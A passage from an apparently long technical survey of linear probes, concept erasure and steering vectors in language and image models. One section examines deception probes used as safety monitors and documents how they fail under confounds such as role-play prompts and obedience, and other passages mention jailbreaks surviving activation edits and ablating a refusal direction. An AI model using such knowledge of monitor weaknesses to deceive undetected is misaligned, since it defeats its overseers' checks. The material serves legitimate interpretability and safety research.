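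Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. Probes carried by their own rule kept 81–91% of the AUROC above chance that the receiving model's own probe achieved. Mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison overstates the probes' advantage, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and understates losses near that limit. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept the larger share in 9 of the 12 cases. By the criteria fixed in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

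Using the wrong rule did much more damage. When the researchers transferred Gemma's mean differences to the other two models as probes, the vectors had almost no effect, compared with 62–81% of the effect of those models' own vectors when transferred as displacements.

### Probes that absorb a correlated concept

So far B has varied independently of A. Now suppose B is more common among the examples with A, as in the earlier example of contaminated means, so that Δμ = a + 0.5b = (1.3, 0.4). If the variation within each class stays the same, the Fisher discriminant becomes (1, −0.125), and a pure B activation scores 0.5, half as much as a pure A activation. The covariance correction removes the probe's response to B when B is only noise within a class, but keeps a response when B helps tell the classes apart. This is the best possible probe for data with the same correlation, but if the correlation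 disappears, the response to B only causes mistakes.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same contamination in image models. They estimated directions for 40 attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" overlapped because the two often appear together in pictures of men. When the researchers added the "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal state, the images gained neckties, but also moustaches and glasses. These vectors were already patterns rather than filters, so switching from probe weights to patterns does not remove contamination that comes from the data, although it does correct the tilt that comes from overlap.

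Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in 2024 that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, because truth occupies two dimensions. True and false statements differ by roughly t + s if they are affirmative and by t − s if they are negated, where t is a general truth direction and s is a polarity-sensitive one. Affirmative statements alone don't distinguish t from s, so a probe fitted only to them may point along t + s. If t and s are orthogonal, this probe's scores for true and false negated statements differ by |t|² − |s|². When s is longer than t, the difference is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes s cancel and leaves t.

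*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* later reproduced this shared two-dimensional space using only pairs of statements with opposite truth values, without truth labels.

### Controlling for the other concepts

If researchers have labels for B as well as A, they can estimate both directions together by fitting each activation as a constant plus one vector for each concept present. This in effect compares examples that differ in A but agree in B, so it recovers a rather than a + 0.5b. Suppose A and B are each present in half the data. Their separate mean differences, a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a, have a cosine of 0.95. Joint regression lowers the cosine to 0.6, the true cosine between a and b.

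*ConceptBasis* applies joint regression to 256 visual concepts in a model that links images and text. It uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep the estimates stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated. The overlap between directions, measured as the root mean square of their cosines, was 0.171 with mean differences and 0.111 with joint regression. Random directions in the 256-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.063, so correlated labels explain much of the excess overlap, but not all of it.

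To reduce the overlap further, *ConceptBasis* trains small networks that reshape the model's output so that the estimated directions separate, which lowered the overlap to 0.057. In searches that add up ten concept directions to find an image, the correct image was then among the top five results in 73% of cases, compared with 57% for mean differences. Regression alone did not improve the searches, and making the directions exactly orthogonal afterwards, without changing the representation, achieved about half of the gain.

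However, the average detection AUROC across the compared concepts fell from 0.907 with mean differences to 0.868. This drop would be expected if part of a probe's accuracy comes from correlated concepts. It also means that choosing directions by accuracy favours the contaminated ones. The method needs a label for every concept on every image, and it cannot correct for unlabelled concepts.

Erogullari and colleagues instead add a penalty on the overlap between vectors while estimating them. With moderate weights, the penalty made the vectors almost exactly orthogonal with little loss of AUROC on average, although "young" became harder to detect and "pale skin" easier. The corrected "necktie" vector added neckties with much less effect on other attributes. But the vectors should be orthogonal only if the model's own directions are. In the two-concept example, the penalty would push the cosine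 past 0.6 to 0, and at least one vector would no longer point along its concept. Joint regression is safer when the labels exist, because the data determine how much overlap remains.

### Measuring what the model itself uses

Correlated data can also mislead researchers who use probes to learn what a model relies on. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with skin-cancer classifiers. They pasted the rim of a microscope lens onto some test images and examined a classifier trained on images without this artifact. As they strengthened the artifact's association with melanoma in the test images, the linear probe's estimate of the artifact's importance rose to as much as 12% of the total, even though the classifier had not changed.

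ICON, the proposed alternative, measures how much of the variance in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. It first finds mutually orthogonal components of the layer that vary together with the concepts and the outcome. It then divides each component's variance among the concepts, assigning any share that several concepts could explain to the strongest contributor. The remaining variance counts as unexplained, a sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete.

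For the untouched classifier, ICON estimated the importance of the microscope artifact at below 1% in the last two layers at every level of correlation. Across classifiers trained to rely on the artifact to different degrees, its importance in the final layer rose to 43%. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error in the two inner layers tested was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, ordinary regression was slightly more accurate than ICON.

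These are audits of image classifiers, and the accuracy may not carry over to language models, whose concepts are harder to list and label. The rule for shared variance is also a convention, and ICON can attribute that variance to the stronger of two correlated concepts when the model relies on the weaker one. A share of variance also doesn't provide a steering direction or measure how behaviour would change after an edit.

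### Training across environments

CARE, the method in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, needs examples from several settings, called environments, such as direct requests and requests disguised as role-play. It fits one shared direction and a correction for each environment, and does not need labels for every other concept. It can also penalise a shared direction that works much better in some environments than in others.

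In the training data, the environment was correlated with the concept being probed. For refusal, 95% of the harmful prompts used adversarial framing and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. For subject–verb agreement, plural subjects mostly came in complex sentences and singular subjects in simple ones. The test data removed or reversed this correlation, so a probe that relied on the environment would make errors. The table gives the percentage of examples classified correctly, using activations from layer 10.

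| Task and model | Direction | Same link as in training | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, GPT-2 | Mean difference | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 | Logistic regression | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 | CARE, shared direction | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | Mean difference | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
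| Refusal, Gemma-2B | CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |

The mean difference for agreement was almost entirely a detector of sentence complexity, but its 93% accuracy on matching data did not reveal this. Penalties for uneven performance did not help much on their own, as three methods that apply them to a single direction reached about 47% on the reversed refusal data. CARE's advantage for refusal also held on a different collection of prompts, WildGuard, where its shared direction reached 79.7% in Gemma, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. The gains were smaller in toxicity tests, where the environments were the social groups that a statement was about.

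CARE does not always solve the problem. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, its shared direction for refusal fell to 44.5% on the reversed data, which is worse than guessing. CARE can only correct for differences between environments that someone has labeled.

The same experiments show that classification accuracy is a poor predictor of how well an intervention works. On the reversed refusal data, Gemma's mean difference classified fewer than half of the prompts correctly, but intervening with it still made the opposite response far more likely than the original one. Across the 30 test settings, the mean difference gave the strongest intervention in 11, and a version of CARE did in the other 19.

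### Deception probes as safety monitors

Developers hope to use probes to monitor models for lies and deception. Such monitoring also depends on correlations, because the probes' training data often come from telling a model to be honest or dishonest. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs therefore fails the test, even though it may be tracking something real.

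In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes initially had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after a character prompt and every true answer after the standard one, so a probe could tell them apart by the prompt alone. When both answers came after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 for a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" and from 0.862 to 0.438 for one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest. It stayed at about 0.90 for a probe trained on true and false replies to identical prompts.

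Another test separated truth from obedience by telling the model to put its answer in square brackets, then comparing a correct answer that broke this rule with a wrong answer that followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956, but this is weak evidence that it tracks truth, because it had scored only 0.196 on the original character data and 0 on a test in which a character privately held a false belief. A probe balanced for negation, following Bürger's earlier work, scored only 0.105, so controlling for negation did not stop obedience from confounding the probe.

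von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, negated facts and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that truth no longer went with obedience. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt. That result is more informative than its perfect scores on the tests for obedience and other confounders, which the training data had been designed to pass. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe also passed those tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 with the characters, so there must be confounders that nobody has identified yet.

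Deception probes also produce false alarms. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports that existing probes often gave high scores to honest texts that superficially resembled deception, including harmless sarcasm and recitation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the choice of training instructions. Their best single probe improved the area under the curve by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They therefore recommend separate probes for specific threats. However, they chose the probes behind the larger figure after seeing the results, and anyone using probes for monitoring would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

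High accuracy on held-out data thus shows that a probe works where the correlations in its training data persist. Some contamination from correlated concepts would be acceptable in a monitor if those correlations always held, but a monitor matters most when a model behaves in a new way, such as lying because a user told it to. Passing tests that deliberately break the likely correlations is much better evidence that a probe detects lies, but adding or removing the probe's direction could still change something else.

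One practical answer is to detect with one vector and intervene with another. Sadeghi and Becker did this for questions that a model could not answer correctly in six attempts, using a probe to select questions and the mean difference to steer the model towards "I don't know". Without the probe, steering changed many uncertain errors to "I don't know", but LLaMA also stopped answering about 7% of the questions it had answered correctly. Using the probe reduced that loss to about 2% and kept 65% of the benefit. For the same number of correct answers lost, steering only the selected questions worked better than steering all of them in all three models. The probe was not always the best selector. In LLaMA, selecting questions by how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer kept 90% of the benefit and lost less than half as many correct answers as steering every question.

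## Erasing a concept by projection

The main methods for erasing a concept use two vectors, the probe's weights from probing and the mean difference from steering. The methods differ in which vector they use to measure how much of the concept is present and which vector they subtract it along.

### Removing the probe's direction

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes whatever direction a probe uses. Researchers train a linear probe, project the activations onto the space orthogonal to its weights, and train a new probe on the result. They repeat this until no probe does better than guessing.

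In the running example, concepts A and B have directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the classes for A differ on average by a, and the best probe for A is p = (1, −0.75). Projecting out p leaves b unchanged, because p is orthogonal to b. But it turns a into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6b, so A can still be read along b. The next probe can only point along b, and projecting that out removes both B and what was left of A.

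Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, measured the side effects of this in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They erased part of speech, a concept with 18 values such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. Their own method, LEACE, erased the concept by removing 17 dimensions. Iterative projection harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods suggest different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. When an edit deletes hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to attribute the harm to one concept.

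Kumar, Tan and Sharma had described the underlying problem in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). According to Belrose and colleagues, that paper shows in theory and in experiments that iterative projection needlessly damages useful parts of the activation that are orthogonal to the erased concept. The method removes the probe's directions, which can differ from the concept's, so orthogonal concept directions are not enough to prevent this damage.

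### Linear guardedness

Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or the cross-entropy of logistic regression. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

If the class means are equal, then for any linear predictor there is a constant guess that does at least as well. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction with the average prediction for that example's class cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, its average over a class is its value at the class mean. That mean is the same for all classes, so the replacement is a constant guess.

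Conversely, suppose a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. Then no small change to the weights can lower the loss, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. That gradient is proportional to the difference between a class's mean and the overall mean, so the two means are equal.

Equal means are the same thing as zero covariance. Let z be 1 for the examples in a class and 0 for the others. For each entry hᵢ of the activation,

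Cov(hᵢ, z) = P(z = 1) × (mean of hᵢ within the class − overall mean of hᵢ)

and this is zero for every entry and every class exactly when the means are equal.

Replacing h with Ph + c, where P is a matrix and c a constant vector, multiplies the covariance between h and the labels by P. For a concept that is either present or absent, this covariance is a multiple of the mean difference Δμ, so the edit erases the concept if and only if PΔμ = 0. This condition requires the kernel of P (the vectors it sends to zero) to contain Δμ, but does not specify the range of P (the set of its possible outputs).

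Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed in 2022, removes Δμ by orthogonal projection. Researchers use the same operation to ablate the refusal direction. One projection is enough for linear guardedness. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends this to concepts with more than two values. Both methods use a projection whose range is orthogonal to its kernel, though linear guardedness does not require this.

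### Oblique projection and LEACE

Belrose and colleagues use four activations to illustrate a drawback that orthogonal projection can have. In each activation, the second number is the first number plus the label, so the label affects only the second number.

| Activation | Label | After orthogonal projection | After oblique projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
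| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits erase the label completely, since each remaining point occurs once with each label. Orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero, so the squared changes are 4, 0, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2. Oblique projection replaces the second number with its best estimate from the first, which changes every activation by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. The oblique edit changes less because it keeps the part of the second number that is unrelated to the label.

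LEACE erases a concept with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. It first whitens the activations, then orthogonally projects them onto the directions that covary with the concept. It converts the resulting component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original activations. A constant term keeps the average activation unchanged.

For a concept that is present or absent, the recipe reduces to

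h − Δμ (w·(h − μ))

where μ is the average activation and w is the Fisher discriminant, scaled so that w·Δμ = 1. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the best probe and subtracts it along the mean difference. The next table applies three methods to the running example, leaving out the constant terms.

| Method | Measures with | Subtracts along | Pure A becomes | Pure B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
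| Iterative projection, one round | p | p | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Mean projection | a | a | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| LEACE | p | a | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only LEACE removes A and leaves B unchanged, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. This works because A and B vary independently in this example. If B were more common when A is present, the difference in means for A would include part of B's direction, and LEACE would remove part of B as well.

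LEACE also doesn't require choosing an inner product. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit minimises the mean squared change under every inner product. Unlike orthogonal projection, LEACE also gives the same edit if one makes an invertible change of coordinates, applies it and changes back, provided that the activations vary in every direction.

Belrose and colleagues tested the practical effect of this difference by erasing part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions instead left it at 0.69. Both methods remove all linearly readable information about part of speech, so more than half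 of the harm from SAL was avoidable. However, SAL also lacks the constant term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection's angle.

LEACE probably causes collateral damage too. It raised the error of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model to 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting words by their frequency alone. Losing only part-of-speech information seems unlikely to make a model worse than one that ignores context.

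Oblique projection can also make vectors longer, which orthogonal projection cannot do. In early experiments, LEACE made the activations at certain layers grow until the model's output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices send the same directions to zero.

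### When plain projection is optimal

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) derives mean projection, the standard removal step in steering, as a special case of LEACE. This holds if the activations have zero mean and whitening would leave them unchanged, because the best probe is then parallel to the mean difference.

Plain projection assumes exactly this condition, and trained models do not satisfy it. If LLaMA's activations had met it, LEACE and SAL would have made the same edit and done the same harm.

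Gaintseva and colleagues mainly study replacing one concept with another. Doubling the subtraction in the standard projection step reflects the activation, which turns the concept into its opposite. Their method, MidSteer, measures the source concept with a covariance-corrected probe, subtracts that amount along the source's direction and adds the same amount along the target's. With an empty target, MidSteer is the same as LEACE.

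One experiment tested replacing toxicity with helpfulness in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. At the highest strength in the main comparison, plain reflection did not reduce toxicity (0.380, from 0.371), and the average score for four unrelated qualities, such as politeness and mathematics, fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. The covariance-corrected reflection kept that score at 8.47 and lowered toxicity to 0.346, while MidSteer kept it at 8.48 and lowered toxicity to 0.281. The covariance correction accounts for nearly all of the improvement in preserving unrelated qualities, and MidSteer's one-way replacement accounts for most of the drop in toxicity.

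Any reflection that turns one concept into another also turns the second into the first. When the researchers turned horses into motorcycles in an image generator, both reflections also turned requested motorcycles into horses, whereas MidSteer left the motorcycles nearly unchanged.

### Preserving the covariance with a task

An edit that changes representations little on average can still remove information that a task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore introduces SPLICE, which reduces the representations' covariance with the unwanted concept to zero while leaving their covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change.

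Like LEACE, SPLICE whitens the activations, projects them, and then undoes the whitening. SPLICE projects along the concept's directions onto a space that contains the task's directions and everything orthogonal to both sets of directions. No solution exists if the concept and the task covary with the activations along the same direction. SPLICE and LEACE make the same edit only if the concept and task directions are orthogonal after whitening, which does not follow from their being orthogonal in the model's original coordinates.

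An edit can preserve a concept's covariance and still distort the concept. Suppose again that A and B tend to occur together, with mean differences a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a. To erase A and protect B, SPLICE must map the first vector to zero and leave the second unchanged. In two dimensions, this determines the whole edit. A pure B activation becomes 0.67a + 1.33b, and a pure A activation becomes −0.33a − 0.67b, which looks like the opposite of B. The edit preserves the average difference between examples with and without B only by exaggerating B in some activations and reversing it in others.

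Holstege and colleagues' own images show something similar. They erased smiling from photographs of faces while protecting glasses, in data where the smiling and glasses labels matched 90% of the time. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without.

### When the choice of projection matters

Theorem 2 of the SPLICE paper limits what any of these refinements can achieve. If two projections have the same kernel but different ranges, a new linear classifier fitted to the edited activations will make exactly the same predictions with either projection. This holds provided that the classifier depends on its input only through an inner product, the loss has a unique minimum and there is no regularisation (no penalty on large weights).

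The proof uses the fact that two activations have the same output under a projection exactly when their difference lies in its kernel. Two projections with the same kernel therefore merge the same activations, so an invertible linear map F turns the outputs of one into the outputs of the other. For any weight vector θ on the first set of outputs, the weight vector (F⁻¹)ᵀθ on the second gives every example the same score. The same sets of scores are therefore available in both cases, so training produces the same one.

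So mean projection, LEACE and SPLICE all leave the same task information available to a new linear classifier. When the unwanted concept and the task overlap, the kernel alone determines how much of that information is lost, whatever the range. The theorem does not cover iterative projection, whose kernel is usually much larger, so some of the damage it does is permanent.

The four-point example shows how the conditions can fail. After orthogonal projection the activations are (x, 0), and after oblique projection they are (x, x), where x is the first number. A classifier can produce the score θx from either, with weights (θ, 0) for the orthogonal version and (θ/2, θ/2) for the oblique one. But the squared length of the weights is θ² for the orthogonal version and θ²/2 for the oblique one, so a penalty on large weights favours the oblique version. The conditions also fail for a component that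 isn't retrained and always uses the second number, because it gets 0 after orthogonal projection and x after oblique projection. This second exception is more important for language models, because the later layers are frozen and process activations as they did before the edit.

Experiments by Holstege and colleagues fit this account. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by profession and gender, and varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training data. They then erased gender and refitted a classifier with a penalty on its weights. When the two labels matched 90% of the time, LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the covariance with profession, SAL kept 0.1%, and SPLICE kept all of it by design. On test data without the correlation, SPLICE gave the highest accuracy, both overall and for the worst-off combination of gender and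 profession. Its advantage disappeared as the researchers weakened the penalty, as Theorem 2 predicts.

On the full dataset, with 28 professions and a weaker link to gender, the original classifier labeled 81.3% of biographies correctly. Without refitting, accuracy was 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLICE. After refitting, it was between 81.5% and 81.6% for all three methods. Nearly all of the gain over orthogonal projection came from the correction for covariance that LEACE already makes.

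Erasing gender in this sense does not make a classifier fair. Belrose and colleagues compared how often a classifier correctly identified the professions of women and of men in the same dataset. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier raised it to 0.158. Linear guardedness makes the average activations of men and women equal over the whole dataset, but the averages can still differ within a single profession, such as nursing or surgery.

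The clearest test with a frozen reader uses language models. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the odds of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They tried to erase the stereotype and keep the facts. For each score, the table shows the factor by which one extra unit multiplies the odds of "he" after an edit at the last layer. A factor of 1 means the score has no effect.

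| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

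All three methods remove the effect of the stereotype about equally well, but SAL, the orthogonal method, also removes most of the effect of the facts. SPLICE always keeps the strongest factual effect, which Holstege and colleagues count as a success, but the result is mixed if the aim is to leave the model's use of facts unchanged. In both Llama 2 models, SPLICE raises the factual effect more than 50% above its original value, while LEACE stays closer to it. Editing the last nine layers of the 7B model raised the factor to 78 with SPLICE and 26 with LEACE.

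Holstege and colleagues also used Winobias, in which a model has to decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to. Half of the 792 test sentences went against the gender stereotype. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three Llama models, especially on the sentences that went against the stereotype. Accuracy with SPLICE fell as they edited more layers, perhaps because it had to preserve the covariance with 40 professions. SPLICE also sometimes failed in middle layers. They have no theory of when it should do better than LEACE.

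### Concepts that linear erasure leaves readable

Activations can linearly guard a concept and still contain information about it. Suppose that activations with the concept lie at −1 or 1, equally often, and activations without it lie at 0. Both classes have mean 0, so the activations linearly guard the concept, but their distance from 0 identifies the concept perfectly. If half of the examples have the concept, even a linear score with a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 75% correctly, because the guarantee covers convex losses, not every cut-off.

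In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that harmfulness is a concept of this kind. They observed a curved boundary between the activations of harmless prompts and those of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also found that many jailbreaks still worked on models with learned edits to their activations.

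They also state a theorem that perfect non-linear erasure is impossible without losing all useful information. According to the theorem, any edit that makes activations independent of a concept, other than replacing them all with a constant, changes them more than replacing them all with their average would. The four-point example contradicts this, because its oblique edit makes the activations independent of the label with a mean squared change of 1, while replacing them all with their average, (0, 0), changes them by 3 on the same measure. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that linear erasure can leave harmfulness readable. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues fine-tune models to name the unsafe concept before they refuse, which is meant to make harmfulness more linear. They report that jailbreaks then succeed much less often.

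In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) keep orthogonal projection but learn which directions to remove, so that the whole distribution of activations matches across classes, not only the mean. They choose orthogonal projection because it preserves distances within the remaining space. Removing more dimensions erases the concept more fully but also discards more of the other information.

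*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) replaces projection with two trained networks. One compresses an activation into a code, and the other rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's label. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the code and the concept. Because the second network receives the label separately, the code only needs to carry the activation's other information. On Bias in Bios with BERT, newly trained non-linear classifiers predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, close to the 54% from always guessing "male". Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 61% for the strongest earlier method at a similar level of erasure, even though only the earlier method used profession labels.

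Their theory assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the activation. To test what happens when it is not, they built artificial data from three independent random numbers and a concept with four values. A setting α controlled how much the concept depended on the first number, from not at all (α = 0) to completely (α = 1). At every setting, a classifier predicted the concept from the code only at the chance rate of 25%, while the second and third numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became harder to recover as α rose, but most of it could still be recovered up to about α = 0.5.

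So the damage in this test was gradual and limited to the information that the concept shared with the rest. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because anyone who could recover the first number exactly could use it to guess the concept. The test concerns statistical dependence, not angles between directions, and the independent parts of real activations are not known in advance.

The same test shows that a classifier can miss damage. Simai and colleagues also used the rebuilding network to convert examples from one value of the concept to another. A classifier accepted every conversion at every setting, but the mean squared distance from the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as α increased. They could calculate this distance because they had built the data. Without conversion, it would have been about 1.5.

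Here too, a frozen language model is a stricter test than a new classifier. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B with rebuilt ones, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the concept did about as much harm, so the damage came from errors in rebuilding, not from removing the concept. They solved this by keeping the original activation and adding only the difference between two rebuilt versions, one with each value of the concept. This lowered the toxicity of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074 and raised perplexity only to 3.8. But because the sum still includes the original activation, the guarantee of independence no longer applies, and the method is now a form of steering.

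## Adding one steering vector

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas projection removes only as much of a concept as each activation contains. The steering vector can change other concepts through contamination or true overlap. In contamination, the estimated vector also contains concepts that often accompanied the target in the training pairs. In true overlap, the vector points exactly along the target concept, but later layers read other concepts along directions that are not orthogonal to it.

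In the running example, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), contamination can turn the estimated vector for A into a + 0.5b. Balanced training pairs would remove the 0.5b term. But adding exactly a would still raise the reading along b by 0.6, however good the training pairs are.

### Telling contamination from true overlap

Contamination is easy to produce by accident. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), a vector for age also changed people's gender when it was built from prompts that contrasted young women with old men. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less visible case, in which models had to say whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it (entailment). When the models failed on contradictions, they almost always answered "entailment",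 so the difference between their successes and failures was mostly a preference for one label. A vector computed from that difference lowered accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

Researchers can tell the two causes apart by varying the training pairs while keeping the model and the target concept the same. True overlap is a property of the model, so a side effect that disappears with balanced pairs came from contamination. A side effect that remains suggests true overlap, unless the pairs still differ in some other way.

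*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on ten concepts. The researchers computed steering vectors from examples with a natural mix of topics, and from an equally large set with about 90% of its examples from one group of topics. Switching to the skewed set lowered the steering score of a vector based on simple averages from 0.565 to 0.306, and the skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Projecting out that direction raised the score to 0.583. Only the data had changed, so contamination caused the drop. The full recovery also suggests that these concepts barely overlap with topic, since the projection would otherwise have removed part of each concept. The researchers' own method, which needs no topic labels, scored 0.543.

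These scores come from AxBench, a benchmark that combines ratings of fluency, instruction following and the presence of the target concept. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that AxBench does not test what happens to other concepts. It also describes a study of clinical data that did, by tracking fixed probes for the target and other concepts as the edit grew stronger. The researchers could change some concepts on their own, but could not suppress age and pathology independently. That looks like true overlap, although the probes would show the same coupling if age and pathology were correlated in the data used to fit them.

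### The least damaging displacement

When directions truly overlap, adding the target's own direction is generally not the gentlest way to raise its reading. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change in the readings of all other features. If δ is the displacement and f is the direction of another feature, this average is

δ·(Mδ), where M is the average of ffᵀ over the other features

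If δ must raise the reading along the target direction d by a fixed amount, the damage is smallest when δ is a multiple of M⁻¹d. This ignores the paper's further condition that the activation keeps its length. If the other features point equally often in all directions, M⁻¹d is parallel to d, so ordinary steering is optimal.

If B is the only other feature in the running example, the best displacement is p = (1, −0.75), which raises the reading along a by 1 and leaves the reading along b unchanged. But if later layers read B along q = (0, 1.25), the same displacement lowers their reading of B by 0.94. The right choice depends on how the model reads its activations, which is unknown for most layers.

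### Dual steering

At the last layer, the model's output depends on the activation λ only through its inner products with the words' output vectors γ(y), which the softmax function converts to probabilities. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues use this to derive a method for steering with a probe, called dual steering.

Like the output vectors, a probe β belongs to the space of readings rather than the space of activations, so, as noted earlier, adding it to λ is justified only in Euclidean geometry. Dual steering first converts the activation into a member of the space of readings:

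φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y), summed over all words y

This dual map gives the average of the words' output vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each word. The method adds a multiple of β to this average and then finds the activation that produces the new average.

Suppose a model can choose only between "father", "mother" and "friend", with output vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the activation (−2, 0), their probabilities are 86.7%, 1.6% and 11.7%. The male–female probe is a multiple of (1, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the activation makes all three words equally likely, so the probability of "friend" nearly triples even though the word has nothing to do with gender. Dual steering instead adds a multiple of (1, 0) to φ, whose second entry here is the probability of "friend". That probability therefore stays at 11.7% when "father" and "mother" reach 44.1% each. In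 activation space, this steering follows a curve from (−2, 0) to about (0, −1.3).

In a real model there is no simple formula for converting back, so the method takes many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where ε is a small number and Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The solution has the same form as M⁻¹d, with this covariance as M. The causal inner product described earlier also uses a covariance of output vectors, but it counts every word in the vocabulary once, whereas here the weights change with the context. If the model is nearly certain of a few words, the equation may have no solution, so the researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance.

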